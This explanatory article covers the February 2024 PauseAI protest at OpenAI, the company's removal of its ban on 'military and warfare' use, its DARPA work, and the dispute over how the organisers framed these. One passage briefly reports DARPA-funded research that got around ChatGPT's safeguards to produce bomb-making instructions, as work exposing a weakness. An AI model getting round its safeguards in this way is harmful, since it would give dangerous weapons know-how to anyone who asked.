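# The February 2024 protest at OpenAI's headquarters over its military-use policy

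## OpenAI, the pause movement and the documents in dispute

On Monday 12 February 2024, dozens of people protested outside the San Francisco headquarters of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Two groups organised the protest: PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, and the smaller No AGI, which opposed building human-level AI at all. They demanded that OpenAI stop developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work, and end its work with the US Department of Defense. A month earlier, OpenAI had removed the words "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses. PauseAI (2024) had announced the protest for 4:30 to 6 pm, and VentureBeat reported from the scene that protesters pleaded with OpenAI engineers leaving for the day to stop working on advanced AI.

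### OpenAI and the fear of AGI

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In early 2024 it sold access to ChatGPT and to an interface that let other firms build its models into their software, but a non-profit governed the company and a cap limited what shareholders could earn. OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that without a cap, the pursuit of profit might lead the company to release something catastrophically dangerous, and that the non-profit could overrule the business when safety required it.

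In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned to the job within days. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told VentureBeat that Altman had bragged in June about the board's power to fire him, but that the board turned out in November not to have that power.

Definitions of AGI vary, even within OpenAI. Its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Elsewhere the company describes AGI more loosely as systems that are generally smarter than humans. The organisers of the February protest quoted the Charter's definition with "all" in place of "most". That sets a much higher bar, because a system could do most paid work better than people and still fail at a good deal of it. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends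 to create machines* (2018) already quotes the definition with "most", so the error was the organisers'.

Developers train a large AI model on data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they cannot simply read off what it will do. Researchers use the word "alignment" for the task of getting a system to pursue what people want. People can notice and correct a failure of alignment in a weak system. Some people fear a system far more capable than its overseers because the overseers may be unable to do this. Elmore doubted that the problem has a solution at all. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, an interview from the weeks before the protest, she wondered whether small misalignments would grow too large once the gap in capability was wide enough. She also worried about more ordinary harms, above all mass job losses and the instability that might follow.

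Prominent AI scientists and executives shared these worries in 2023. That spring, hundreds of AI scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. PauseAI (2023), announcing a protest in Melbourne, supported this concern with a survey of AI safety researchers whose estimates of the risk ranged from 2% to 98% and averaged 30%. That average deserves little weight because the researchers disagreed so widely and because people who go into AI safety tend to already think the danger is serious.

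OpenAI accepted much of this. It wrote of "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption" and promised to act as if the risks were existential, meaning that they threatened humanity's survival or its whole future. But it thought that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable, and that the safest course was to release stronger systems gradually, so that people could learn from each one and institutions could adapt. The protesters thought this amounted to building dangerous systems to learn how dangerous they were.

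### Six months, or until it is safe

The demand for a pause had become famous a year earlier with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival. The letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. Work on AI in general could continue, with more effort on making existing systems accurate and easier to interpret.

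The institute's letter also challenged OpenAI. The company had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The institute replied, "We agree. That point is now."

The signatories included OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, as The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* noted at the time. PauseAI's announcement for February 2024 put the number of signatures at over 33,000, which fits the count of 33,705 on a saved copy of the Future of Life Institute's letter. The count later fell to 31,810, presumably because the institute removed false or duplicate names. The signatories had endorsed a pause of at least six months, which would have been over by the time of the protest. No leading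 lab had paused, and PauseAI US was by then asking for much more than the letter had.

Elmore told VentureBeat that her group wanted "a global, indefinite pause on frontier development of AGI until it's safe", where "frontier" means the most capable systems of the day. She told The Inside View that the pause would cover any training run that takes significantly more resources than existing models did, and that ideally an international treaty would govern it, as one does nuclear weapons. The pause would have no set end date. Developers would have to show that the next system was safe before they built it, and governments, not the labs, would enforce that requirement. The letter had already included the principle that powerful systems should come only once people are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable, and Elmore made that principle her demand.

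She did not promise that the pause would ever end. She said that if fifty years of research brought no assurance of safety, people might decide not to build the technology. A breakthrough would change her mind, such as a way to predict from a model's internal numbers what it will do before anyone runs it. A given sum of money or number of researchers would not be enough, because the research might only confirm that the problem has no solution.

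Much of the interview was about objections to all this. Some people who shared Elmore's fears preferred a "surgical pause", which would begin when it would do the most good, after researchers had learned as much as they safely could from stronger models. Elmore thought this was hopeless, since anyone who knew where the danger began would already have solved much of the problem, and since governments are so slow that campaigners have to start asking early. Her interviewer pointed out that campaigning for a pause in 2019, before ChatGPT, would have been largely a waste of effort, and that safety research had also sped up as the models improved. This is a fair point in hindsight, but it gives no method for picking the right moment in advance, which a surgical pause requires.

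Elmore called "overhang" the most serious technical objection to a pause. During a pause on large training runs, chips might keep accumulating and researchers might keep finding more efficient methods. When the pause ended or somebody broke it, developers could suddenly build a system so far beyond its predecessors that experience with the older ones would be a poor guide, and the pause would have caused any resulting accident. Elmore answered that data centres are the main customers for such chips, so a pause would mean fewer chips and less work on algorithms. She conceded that regulators would have to watch algorithms as well as chips, which is harder. Her answer seems only half convincing, because a ban on training bigger models would still let companies run their existing ones, and running models for millions of users also takes a great many chips.

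A pause in the United States alone would not bind Chinese developers. Elmore wanted a worldwide treaty, but she thought the Americans should go first because they were ahead, and she found it absurd to keep working towards a lethal technology just because somebody else might. Her reasoning holds if the danger is an AI that nobody can control, since it would be as deadly to its builders as to anyone else. It does little to answer someone who mainly fears a rival government with a powerful AI that obeys it.

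### PauseAI before February 2024

According to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023 and took the name from the open letter. He had put his job on hold to do it. Elmore was still incorporating the American counterpart, PauseAI US, when she gave the interview. In the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore*, she writes that the letter showed her a way to help that nobody was trying.

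Elmore has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has many members who worry about AI. The people she knew there had long assumed that the public would not understand the danger and that politicians would think them mad for raising it, so they had worked on technical research and tried to influence the labs from inside. After the letter, polls showed strong public support for regulating AI. Elmore took this as proof that the assumption was out of date, and when others did not share her enthusiasm for street protest, she started organising it herself.

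*Go Mobilize* (2023), a study of what AI campaigners could learn from the European protests against genetically modified crops, dates the first public protests over catastrophic AI risk to that same year, and adds that nobody had yet done significant research on whether such protests work. PauseAI keeps a list of them, which begins as follows:

- 19 to 22 May: Google DeepMind, London
- 20 May: OpenAI, San Francisco
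- 23 May: Microsoft, Brussels

Protests followed over the summer at the UN building in New York, in Parliament Square in London, in Melbourne and in the Netherlands, with several more in London. PauseAI's *About Us* gives Brussels as the group's first public action, which conflicts with the group's own list. The list probably includes events held by like-minded people before the group had properly formed.

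The May 2023 protest at OpenAI is the closest precedent for the one in February. PauseAI's *San Francisco's 3-Day Picket* (2023) invited people to the company's building on 18th Street for three days of peaceful picketing. The picketers wanted an international summit on AI safety, and they chose OpenAI because its GPT-4 was in the lead. They said they had "a lot of respect" for OpenAI and its staff and thought the company was in the perfect position to support a pause. Nine months later, the organisers wrote that OpenAI "cannot be trusted".

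Elmore's first protest was in September 2023, at Meta's building in San Francisco, against the company's release of its language models for anyone to download. She counted 25 people. Her next was part of an international day of protest on 21 October, with events in seven places in six countries, according to *Tomorrow, the largest AI safety protest ever*. The campaigners aimed that one at the British government's AI Safety Summit, and some of them also protested at the summit, at Bletchley Park, on 1 November. To Elmore's surprise, the small protest at Meta got much more press than the San Francisco protest in October. She was not sure why, but she suspected that journalists and passers-by understand a quarrel with a company more easily than a message to a summit in another country. This was partly why she protested at OpenAI next.

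### A charter, a usage policy and a contract

A change to one of OpenAI's documents prompted the protest, and much of the later argument over whether the organisers had been fair to the company depends on which document that was.

OpenAI's Charter contains the company's mission, its definition of AGI and a handful of principles. In one of them, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. The Charter has nothing specific about armies or weapons. Its closest provision is a commitment to avoid enabling uses of AI "that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power", and people could disagree about whether a given military project falls under that.

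A usage policy tells customers what they may do with a product. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), a later version, prohibits academic dishonesty, for example. OpenAI can change these rules at any time and does so fairly often. Its changelog has entries for February 2023, January 2024, and January and October 2025. The change of 10 January 2024 prompted the protest. The Intercept (2024) reported that OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" that day.

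Finally, a contract commits the company to specific work for a client. The relevant example is OpenAI's work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Verdict quoted a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI was "already working with DARPA" on cybersecurity tools to protect the open-source software (software whose code anyone can read and reuse) that critical infrastructure depends on.

OpenAI's policy change, its work for the Pentagon and its Charter are easy to confuse. Lifting a ban on military customers does not mean a company has any, and work for a military customer may have nothing to do with weapons. Neither step changes the company's stated purpose, although critics may well think it betrays that purpose. In January 2024 OpenAI changed its usage policy but not its Charter. Outsiders knew little about the Pentagon work, and Elmore said in an interview before the protest that she did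 not know the nature of the relationship. In the same interview she said that OpenAI had amended its "charter" to remove the part about militaries, but the Charter has no such part.

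## What OpenAI changed in its rules on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including weapons development and "military and warfare". In the 10 January version, OpenAI told users not to harm themselves or others with the service and gave weapons as an example. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, which broke the story, quotes both versions, and The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* has screenshots of them.

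| | Until 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | No "activity that has high risk of physical harm" | Do not "use our service to harm yourself or others" |
| Weapons | "weapons development" | "develop or use weapons" |
| Armed forces | "military and warfare" | No mention |

The old list named a whole field of activity, "military and warfare", but the new one names only harmful acts. After the change, someone who wondered whether an army could use ChatGPT had to work out whether a particular task would hurt anyone, instead of looking for the word "military". The new text mentions injuring people, destroying property and breaking into computer systems. It is also wider in one respect, because it covers using weapons as well as developing them, but "military and warfare" presumably covered an army's use of its weapons already, so this addition mostly affects civilians.

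PauseAI's announcement of the protest quoted the old rule as a ban on "activities that have a high chance of causing harm". OpenAI had written "physical harm", which is narrower, but the organisers quoted the key phrase, "military and warfare", correctly.

The old rule could be read in two ways. It may have classed all military use as dangerous, which would have barred an army from using ChatGPT even for harmless tasks such as planning a canteen menu. Or the heading may have limited the examples under it, so that the rule banned a military task only if somebody could get hurt. The word "including", which linked the heading to the examples, favours the blanket ban. OpenAI's own staff gave different accounts of the rule. Anna Makanju, the vice president of global affairs, called it "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" in an interview for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military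 on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). A spokesperson said that it "was not clear" whether the rule had allowed the military work OpenAI approved of.

### Targeting, paperwork and software security

How much the change matters depends on what the military wants to do. The old policy banned software that helps officers decide what to strike on any reading, because it is military and people may die. The new policy also bans such software if it picks out the targets, since that is hard to separate from using a weapon. But armies do a lot of analysis before anyone chooses a target. In Ukraine, according to the news site Semafor, software that analyses large amounts of data alerts artillery crews to nearby Russian targets, so that they can fire much sooner. A language model that only summarised reports for such a system would neither develop a weapon nor fire one. OpenAI could plausibly argue that this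 use complied with the new policy, though it could hardly have said the same under the old one.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix declined to tell The Intercept whether the ban on harm covered all military use. He said only that the military, like everyone else, may not use OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property. His answer does not resolve the Ukrainian case.

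Besides the policy, OpenAI builds safeguards into its models that make them refuse some requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept (2026) asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. Such refusals may stop a member of the public, but a military customer could ask OpenAI for a version with looser safeguards. The Intercept argues that the safeguards would have to be much looser for a model to be of any use in targeting.

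The two texts differ most over paperwork. If a supply officer uses ChatGPT to process procurement orders, the old blanket ban on military use forbids it, even though the paperwork itself puts nobody at risk, while the new text does not clearly forbid it. The Intercept objected that even peaceful help of this kind aids an institution whose main purpose is lethal. This is true, but the objection is too broad, since it applies equally to the company that runs the army's payroll. A better objection is that some orders are for missiles, and the January 2024 text leaves unclear whether processing such an order counts as helping to develop or use weapons. A later version of the policy bans weapons "procurement" by name, which suggests that the earlier wording had left a gap.

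OpenAI gave the example of a tool for a military agency that finds and repairs flaws in open-source software that civilian infrastructure depends on. The blanket reading of the old rule forbids this work because the customer is military, but the narrower reading and the new text both allow it. The ban on "unauthorized activities" against computer systems matters here because someone who can find flaws to repair them can also find flaws to break in. The ban does not specify whose authorisation counts when the intruder is a government.

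OpenAI removed the ban altogether, which opened the way for paperwork, coding and data analysis as well as cybersecurity. It could have kept the ban and added an exception for defensive work if it had wanted to allow only cybersecurity.

### Was the change quiet?

OpenAI changed the policy page on 10 January and added a dated note to the changelog at its foot, saying it had updated its rules "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". The Intercept still put "quietly" in its headline, and PauseAI wrote that OpenAI had acted "without any announcement".

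The note didn't mention armies, however, so readers had to compare the two versions to notice the removal. Hardly anybody did so until The Intercept published its report on 12 January, as Palazzolo noted in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, a newsletter from the technology publication The Information.

OpenAI had used the same changelog before to announce that it was dropping requirements. In October 2022 it wrote that developers no longer needed to wait for approval as long as they followed the policies, and two weeks later that they no longer had to register their applications. The end of a ban on military use was surely of more interest to the public than either of those changes, but OpenAI described it as making the rules clearer. Even allowing for how short changelog entries are, "quietly" is a fair word for the removal. PauseAI's phrase is also fair if it refers to the military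 wording, but not if it refers to the whole rewrite.

### OpenAI's two explanations

In his first explanation to The Intercept, Felix wrote that OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply, because everyday users could now build GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT. This is partly convincing. The news site OODA Loop pointed out that OpenAI opened its GPT Store, where people share those versions, on the same day that it changed the policy. Many more people without lawyers would now have to follow the rules, and Felix's example, "Don't harm others", is easy to remember. But readability does not explain why OpenAI kept weapons as an example and dropped the military, because the three words it removed had not made the document hard to read.

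In a later email, Felix said OpenAI had also made the change because it wanted to pursue certain "national security use cases that align with our mission", and he cited the work with DARPA. OpenAI sent a fuller statement to the technology site Engadget, which added it to its article *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* on 14 January. In that statement, the company said it had been unsure whether the old rule allowed such work and now wanted "the ability to have these discussions". A spokesperson told the broadcaster CNBC more bluntly, in a story carried by NBC San Diego, that OpenAI wanted to provide clarity and to allow the military uses it agreed with.

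The Washington Times (2024) reported on 16 January that OpenAI had rewritten its rules to let its work with the Defense Department go ahead, amid confusion over whether that work broke the rules.

Both explanations can be true, since a company tidying up a long document may well also remove a line that is in its way. But anyone who heard only the first explanation would have come away with the wrong idea, and OpenAI gave the second only after journalists started asking. OpenAI also used "clarity" in two senses. It first meant that ordinary users could understand the rules, and later that OpenAI and the Pentagon could talk about working together. The new text was less clear than the old one for an outsider who wanted to know what the military could do with ChatGPT, because the old one at least suggested an answer.

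### How three experts read the new wording

The Intercept asked several experts about the change, including Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, who had earlier worked on systems safety at OpenAI. In 2022 she had written a paper with OpenAI researchers that warned about military use, so the company already knew of the risk. She thought the new policy put legality ahead of safety. Armies may lawfully develop weapons and fight wars, so a rule based on the law restrains them less than one based on danger. This criticism seems a little too strong, because the new text still bans developing weapons whether or not it is lawful. Khlaaf also warned that language models are biased and produce false information, and that using them in war would cause more civilian casualties. This is a serious objection to using them to help choose targets, but a much weaker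 one to using them to fill in forms.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thought the change from "military and warfare" to "weapons" left room for OpenAI to support an army's operations as long as it did not help develop a weapon in the narrow sense. In her view, it would be "disingenuous" to contribute to a fighting system while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control. The Ukrainian artillery software is a good example of her point. Her reading stays closest to the text and does not depend on guessing at OpenAI's motives.

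Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI, said that AI systems were being used to target civilians in Gaza, which made it a notable moment to delete the words. She did not say that OpenAI's models were among those systems. She also found the remaining language vague and wondered how OpenAI meant to enforce it.

The Intercept quoted nobody outside OpenAI who welcomed the change. Makanju defended it by saying that democracies "need to be in the lead on this technology". This view had become common in Silicon Valley. In 2018 thousands of Google employees had protested against a Pentagon project, but by 2024, as Semafor reported, Google had earned hundreds of millions from defence contracts, and tension with China and the war in Ukraine had removed many of the industry's qualms. If rival governments will build military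 AI anyway, a company that refuses all military work may only be leaving it to somebody with fewer scruples. That argument could justify cybersecurity tools, but it could also justify a targeting aid, and OpenAI said it was not offering anything of the kind.

### What the public knew about the Pentagon work

Most of what outsiders knew by the day of the protest came from an interview Makanju gave at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 16 January, in which she described two pieces of work.

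One was the cybersecurity work with DARPA, which was running a competition called the AI Cyber Challenge. According to Bloomberg, contestants were to build software that automatically fixes vulnerabilities and defends infrastructure against attack, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were also helping DARPA with the competition. Stars and Stripes (2024), a newspaper for the American armed forces, adds that the competition was to last two years and that OpenAI had announced its part in August 2023, five months before it lifted the ban.

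The other project, on preventing suicide among veterans, was reported in much less detail. Bloomberg described initial talks with the US government, while Stars and Stripes wrote that OpenAI had "teamed up" with the Defense Department to explore the idea. Makanju said OpenAI had been "exploring whether it can assist". She gave no further details of either project. She said the United States had not asked OpenAI to limit its work with foreign militaries, but that the company was focusing on American security agencies for now.

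According to PauseAI's announcement, TIME reported on 17 January that OpenAI "would be taking the Pentagon as a client". This report was most likely Bloomberg's account of the interview, since TIME often republishes Bloomberg's stories and an updated version of the Davos story, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ends Military Ban for Cybersecurity, Veteran Projects* (2024), is time-stamped early on 17 January. Bloomberg wrote that OpenAI "is working with the Pentagon on a number of projects" and called this a departure from the earlier ban.

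The organisers were right that OpenAI had confirmed a relationship with the Pentagon, but calling the Pentagon a client made the relationship sound more commercial than anyone had shown it to be. OpenAI had described helping with a competition and holding some early talks, and Bloomberg did not call the Pentagon a client or mention a price or contract. The organisers also wrote as though the relationship had not yet begun, when the DARPA work had started the previous summer.

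### Whether the old ban had kept the military out

OpenAI's role in DARPA's competition is a reason to doubt that the ban worked as written. The company either thought the rule did not cover this work or was unsure and went ahead anyway. Its statement to Engadget suggests that it was unsure.

OpenAI had also avoided saying how it would apply the rule. In March 2023 Phillip Chudoba, an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the armed forces and the spy agencies, told a conference that his agency was looking at ChatGPT. He imagined combining such a tool with the agency's data to predict things that a human analyst might miss. The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) took this to be exactly what OpenAI had forbidden under two entries on its list, "military and warfare" and "high risk government decision-making". When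 The Intercept asked about enforcement, an OpenAI spokesperson replied with a link to the policy and declined to comment further.

The policy did not oblige OpenAI to act on violations. In the February 2023 version, OpenAI told customers that if it discovered a violation, it "may ask you to make necessary changes", and that they might lose their accounts for repeated or serious violations.

Chudoba was describing a hope, not announcing a project, and so was Kimberly Sablon, a Pentagon official who told a conference the same week that there was "a lot of good" in language models for the department. But there is some evidence of actual military use while the ban stood. In October 2023 a DARPA programme manager, Alvaro Velasquez, said that he had funded research that got around ChatGPT's safeguards and made it produce instructions for building a bomb, The Washington Times reported. The research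 was meant to expose a weakness, which is useful to everyone, including OpenAI, but a military agency had paid for it, and on the blanket reading the rule made no exception for such work. The Intercept also concluded, from the customised versions of ChatGPT on offer in January 2024, that American military personnel were already using the technology to speed up paperwork. Users could have built and shared those tools without any decision by the Pentagon, so they are better evidence of what individual soldiers were doing than of policy.

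The ban was probably not the main thing keeping the Pentagon from buying generative AI, which produces text or images. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, said in November 2023 that her department had found more than 180 instances where the technology could be useful. But she also said that most of the commercial systems were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles, so it was unlikely to buy many of them, whatever the suppliers' rules allowed.

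The military could also get OpenAI's models through Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which resells them and has its own contracts with the armed forces. Suchman and Myers West pointed to this partnership in January 2024. In April, after the protest, The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) revealed that Microsoft had proposed OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, to the Defense Department. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Pitched the US Military on Using Azure OpenAI’s DALL-E for Battle* dates the presentation to October 2023, when OpenAI's ban was still in force. One suggestion was to use DALL-E to create images for training battle management systems, the software that helps commanders follow and direct the fighting. More ordinary suggestions included analysing documents and maintaining machines, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft proposed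 using DALL-E to US military last year*.

Microsoft said that it had suggested the battlefield use but had not carried it out, and OpenAI had no part in preparing the presentation. The presentation shows that Microsoft felt free to offer the Pentagon a use of OpenAI's technology that OpenAI's own rules forbade, but it is not evidence that the Pentagon used the technology that way. OpenAI's ban could not keep its models away from the armed forces unless Microsoft enforced it too.

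## How the organisers tied military work to the demand for a pause

Elmore was already planning to protest at OpenAI when the company changed its rule on military use on 10 January. She said the day after the protest that she had started planning a general protest against the company about a month and a half ahead, which puts the start around New Year. After news came out about the policy change and then about the Pentagon, the organisers decided to demand that OpenAI reverse course.

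By the time she wrote this, one of the protesters had accused her of misleading people about the military work, so she had a reason to play down its importance. But she had told The Inside View much the same before the protest. She said she had planned to keep the event general and had chosen OpenAI because it was the leading AI developer, so the military work gave her a topic for a protest she would have held anyway.

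### The big ask and the small ask

PauseAI US makes two kinds of demand. The "big ask" is always the pause. A "small ask" is a narrower demand for one protest, usually about something in the news, that the company could meet without giving up its whole business. In February 2024 the small ask was that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients.

Elmore seems to have settled during the interview on asking OpenAI to roll back its Pentagon work. She had already decided to put the military client at the top of her press release, but when the interviewer asked what she wanted from OpenAI short of stopping everything, she could only suggest that it be more accountable for its "charter". Max, a listener who had joined the live conversation, asked whether rolling back the Pentagon work would count as a small ask, and Elmore called that a great suggestion.

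She was not fond of small asks, which felt "very performative" to her because she knew the company would refuse and she was asking mainly to look reasonable. She said a small ask had never brought her a new recruit, but the general idea of a pause had. She also thought she had put too much work into topical protests, with their long briefing documents, and wanted simpler events where people could turn up with a home-made sign and no special knowledge.

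A topical demand offers a news peg, a current event that gives a journalist a reason to write about a protest today. Elmore's protest at Meta had one. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, jacobjacob dates the protest to 29 September 2023 and describes it as being against "irreversible proliferation", since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Elmore suspected that many of the journalists who called her already had complaints about Meta and that her protest let them turn those complaints into a story.

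McCarthy, McPhail and Smith's *Images of protest* compared police records of demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1991 with coverage in The New York Times, The Washington Post and three national television networks. The strongest predictors of coverage were a demonstration's estimated size and its importance to whatever issue the media were following. The Communication Initiative, summarising research of this kind, suggests that good timing and a link to current events may matter more to organisers than a large turnout. Elmore told The Inside View that her numbers had reached a plateau, so the topic was easier to change than the turnout. However, these findings are about national media in the capital before the web, and a technology site may choose its stories differently.

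The organisers' smaller demand, about the Pentagon, risked crowding out their larger one, for a pause. In PauseAI's announcement, the only sentence with the words "we will demand" is about the Pentagon. The organisers argued for the pause separately, and their argument was decent but unrelated to military work. It relied largely on quotes from Altman. He had said that people should hit the brakes if AI models were improving in ways that they did not fully understand, and on another occasion that predicting the next model's abilities was a "fun guessing game" for OpenAI's staff. The organisers concluded that his condition for hitting the brakes had been met.

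Mikhail Samin criticised the announcement within a day or so of attending the protest, in a post on a forum for effective altruists titled *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (2024). In the discussion under the post, he wrote that he did not understand how the Pentagon demand could be the small ask when the announcement was mostly about it. Elmore thought that most onlookers would only take in "Pause AI". She was probably thinking of passers-by, who see the signs, and Samin of people deciding whether to attend, who read the announcement.

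### The argument from trust

The organisers did have an argument that connected the two demands. They compressed most of it into one sentence of the announcement, in which they wrote that OpenAI could not be trusted if it revised its ethical and safety boundaries "out of convenience". Elmore added the political conclusion when she told VentureBeat that "self governance is not enough for these companies". Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

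1. OpenAI set itself an ethical boundary when it prohibited military use.
2. It removed the boundary when the boundary became inconvenient.
3. A company that does this cannot be relied on to restrain itself.
4. Governments therefore have to restrain it, and they should do so by pausing the development of more advanced AI.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, rejected the idea that OpenAI had set itself a boundary at all. He had attended an earlier PauseAI protest but stayed away from this one. In a comment under Samin's post, he argued that terms of service commit users to a company but hardly ever commit the company to its users. LessWrong, for example, may tell users not to send its servers too many automated requests in quick succession, but it has not promised to turn away everyone who does, and it has made exceptions for search engines and people who build useful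 tools. Habryka thought it "kind of deceptive", though not egregious, to say OpenAI had gone back on a commitment.

He is right that a usage policy is not a promise, but his example suits his argument a little too well. A limit on automated requests protects LessWrong, which can waive it without hurting anyone, whereas a ban on military use protects people who have never used ChatGPT or agreed to its terms. Outsiders will naturally read such a ban as a statement of what the company is willing to help with, and OpenAI's own Makanju had read it just as broadly. OpenAI had therefore told the public something about its conduct, even if it had not promised to keep the policy.

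Samin had a different reason for denying that this was an ethical boundary. He wrote that the policy covered only the services OpenAI offered to the public, so the company could always have signed a separate agreement with the Pentagon, even one to develop weapons. This may well be legally correct, and it would explain how OpenAI could work with DARPA while the ban stood. But OpenAI said it had been unsure whether the old rule allowed such work, and it would have had no reason to be unsure if Samin was right.

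Elmore backed down on the wording but not on the demand. She told Habryka that she might have treated the policy as a contractual commitment because she had confused it with OpenAI's Charter, and that she had corrected the document's name in a hurry without rethinking the rest. In hindsight, she would have removed the language that implied hypocrisy. She still thought it was worth drawing attention to OpenAI's move to work with militaries and asking the company to reverse it, whichever document had changed.

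She conceded more than she needed to. She had asked VentureBeat what "the point of these policies" was if OpenAI could do what it wanted regardless. Habryka would answer that they exist to govern customers. If so, the public could never have relied on the ban, and a reliable limit on OpenAI's military work would require a contract or a law. His objection therefore strengthens the case for outside regulation, even though it defeats the charge that OpenAI broke its word.

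The organisers' claim that OpenAI had acted out of convenience was weaker. Samin thought the company had rewritten the policy mostly to make it easier to read, but that cannot have been the only reason, because OpenAI also said that it wanted to pursue some national security work. A company can drop a rule because it loses business by keeping it, or because it has decided that the rule is too broad and blocks useful work, such as making civilian software safer. Only the first is a reason for distrust. Elmore told The Inside View that she did not know why OpenAI had made the change, although the company had by then given its reasons to the press.

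Elmore's interviewer was uneasy about accusing OpenAI when so little was known about the Pentagon work. She replied that OpenAI was deliberately keeping campaigners from knowing, and asked whether they were supposed to wait until they were sure. That is a reasonable argument for demanding information, but a poor basis for a claim about OpenAI's motives. The organisers have better evidence in how little OpenAI volunteered about the policy change.

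### The board that could fire Altman

One revised policy would be weak evidence that a company cannot restrain itself. Elmore also cited Altman's boast in June 2023 that the board could fire him. She thought his firing and reinstatement that November had disproved it.

Altman did say something like this. According to Analytics India Magazine, Emily Chang of Bloomberg told him he had an incredible amount of power and asked why people should trust him. "You shouldn't," Altman replied, adding that the board could fire him and that he thought this was important. The date is plausible too, since Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, reported on his appearance at Bloomberg's technology summit in San Francisco on 22 June. Elmore calls this "bragging", but Altman was offering the board as a reason why nobody had to take him on trust, so he had already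 agreed with half of her argument.

Her account of November is less accurate, because the board did fire Altman on 17 November. Its stated reason, as quoted by Quartz, was that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Fortune (2023) explained that OpenAI's directors could do this only because they had unusual power and did not answer to shareholders. *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'* (Pringle, 2024) describes what followed. More than 700 employees signed a letter saying they would resign unless Altman returned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and supposedly a key figure in the dismissal, also signed. Microsoft hired Altman and offered to match the pay of anyone who followed him. Within days he was OpenAI's chief executive again.

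In Davos the following January, Altman said of his earlier remark, "The board did that", and added that the board had had all of the power. The directors did have the formal power to remove him, but they could not keep him out, because the staff and the main investor were ready to carry on the work elsewhere. Makanju, sitting beside him, attributed his return to pressure from employees. Elmore would have been correct if she had said that the board could not make the dismissal last, and that is enough for her argument, because OpenAI had told the public about a safeguard that failed the first time anybody used it against Altman.

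It is harder to say whether this counts against OpenAI. The staff and Microsoft may have overridden directors who had good grounds and whose job was to restrain the company, or the staff may have corrected the directors' mistake. Elmore said in the interview that the affair would have been perfect for a protest, except that she could not work out whether it was exactly what she wanted or the opposite. The staff's motives are also disputed. Altman took their letter as a sign of commitment to the mission, but former employees later pointed to financial incentives and internal distrust, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

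The restraint also failed differently in the two cases. OpenAI rewrote its usage policy itself, whereas in November the board's powers did not change but other people made them useless. In both cases, everyone who could have upheld the restraint worked for OpenAI, had invested in it or sat on its board. The comparison therefore supports the case for outside regulation better than it supports an accusation of bad faith.

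### From distrust to a pause

The last step in the argument, from distrusting OpenAI to demanding a pause, is the largest. Someone who accepts that OpenAI cannot police itself might conclude only that it needs inspections, a licence or a law on military sales. To support a pause, they would also have to believe, as Elmore did, that nobody knows how to make AGI safe and that a mistake could be irreversible. The dispute over the usage policy does not strengthen that belief. Elmore was more flexible than her slogan suggested, and told The Inside View that she would be very happy with a compromise that only slowed development, such as licensing AI hardware.

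Elmore's interviewer asked why economic incentives would not overwhelm a regulator too, when they had just overwhelmed OpenAI's governance structure. Elmore did not really answer, and instead discussed whether AI development might never restart after a pause. A partial answer is that OpenAI's employees could threaten to move to Microsoft because Microsoft was free to continue their work, and a law would bind both companies. Either company could still lobby to weaken the law.

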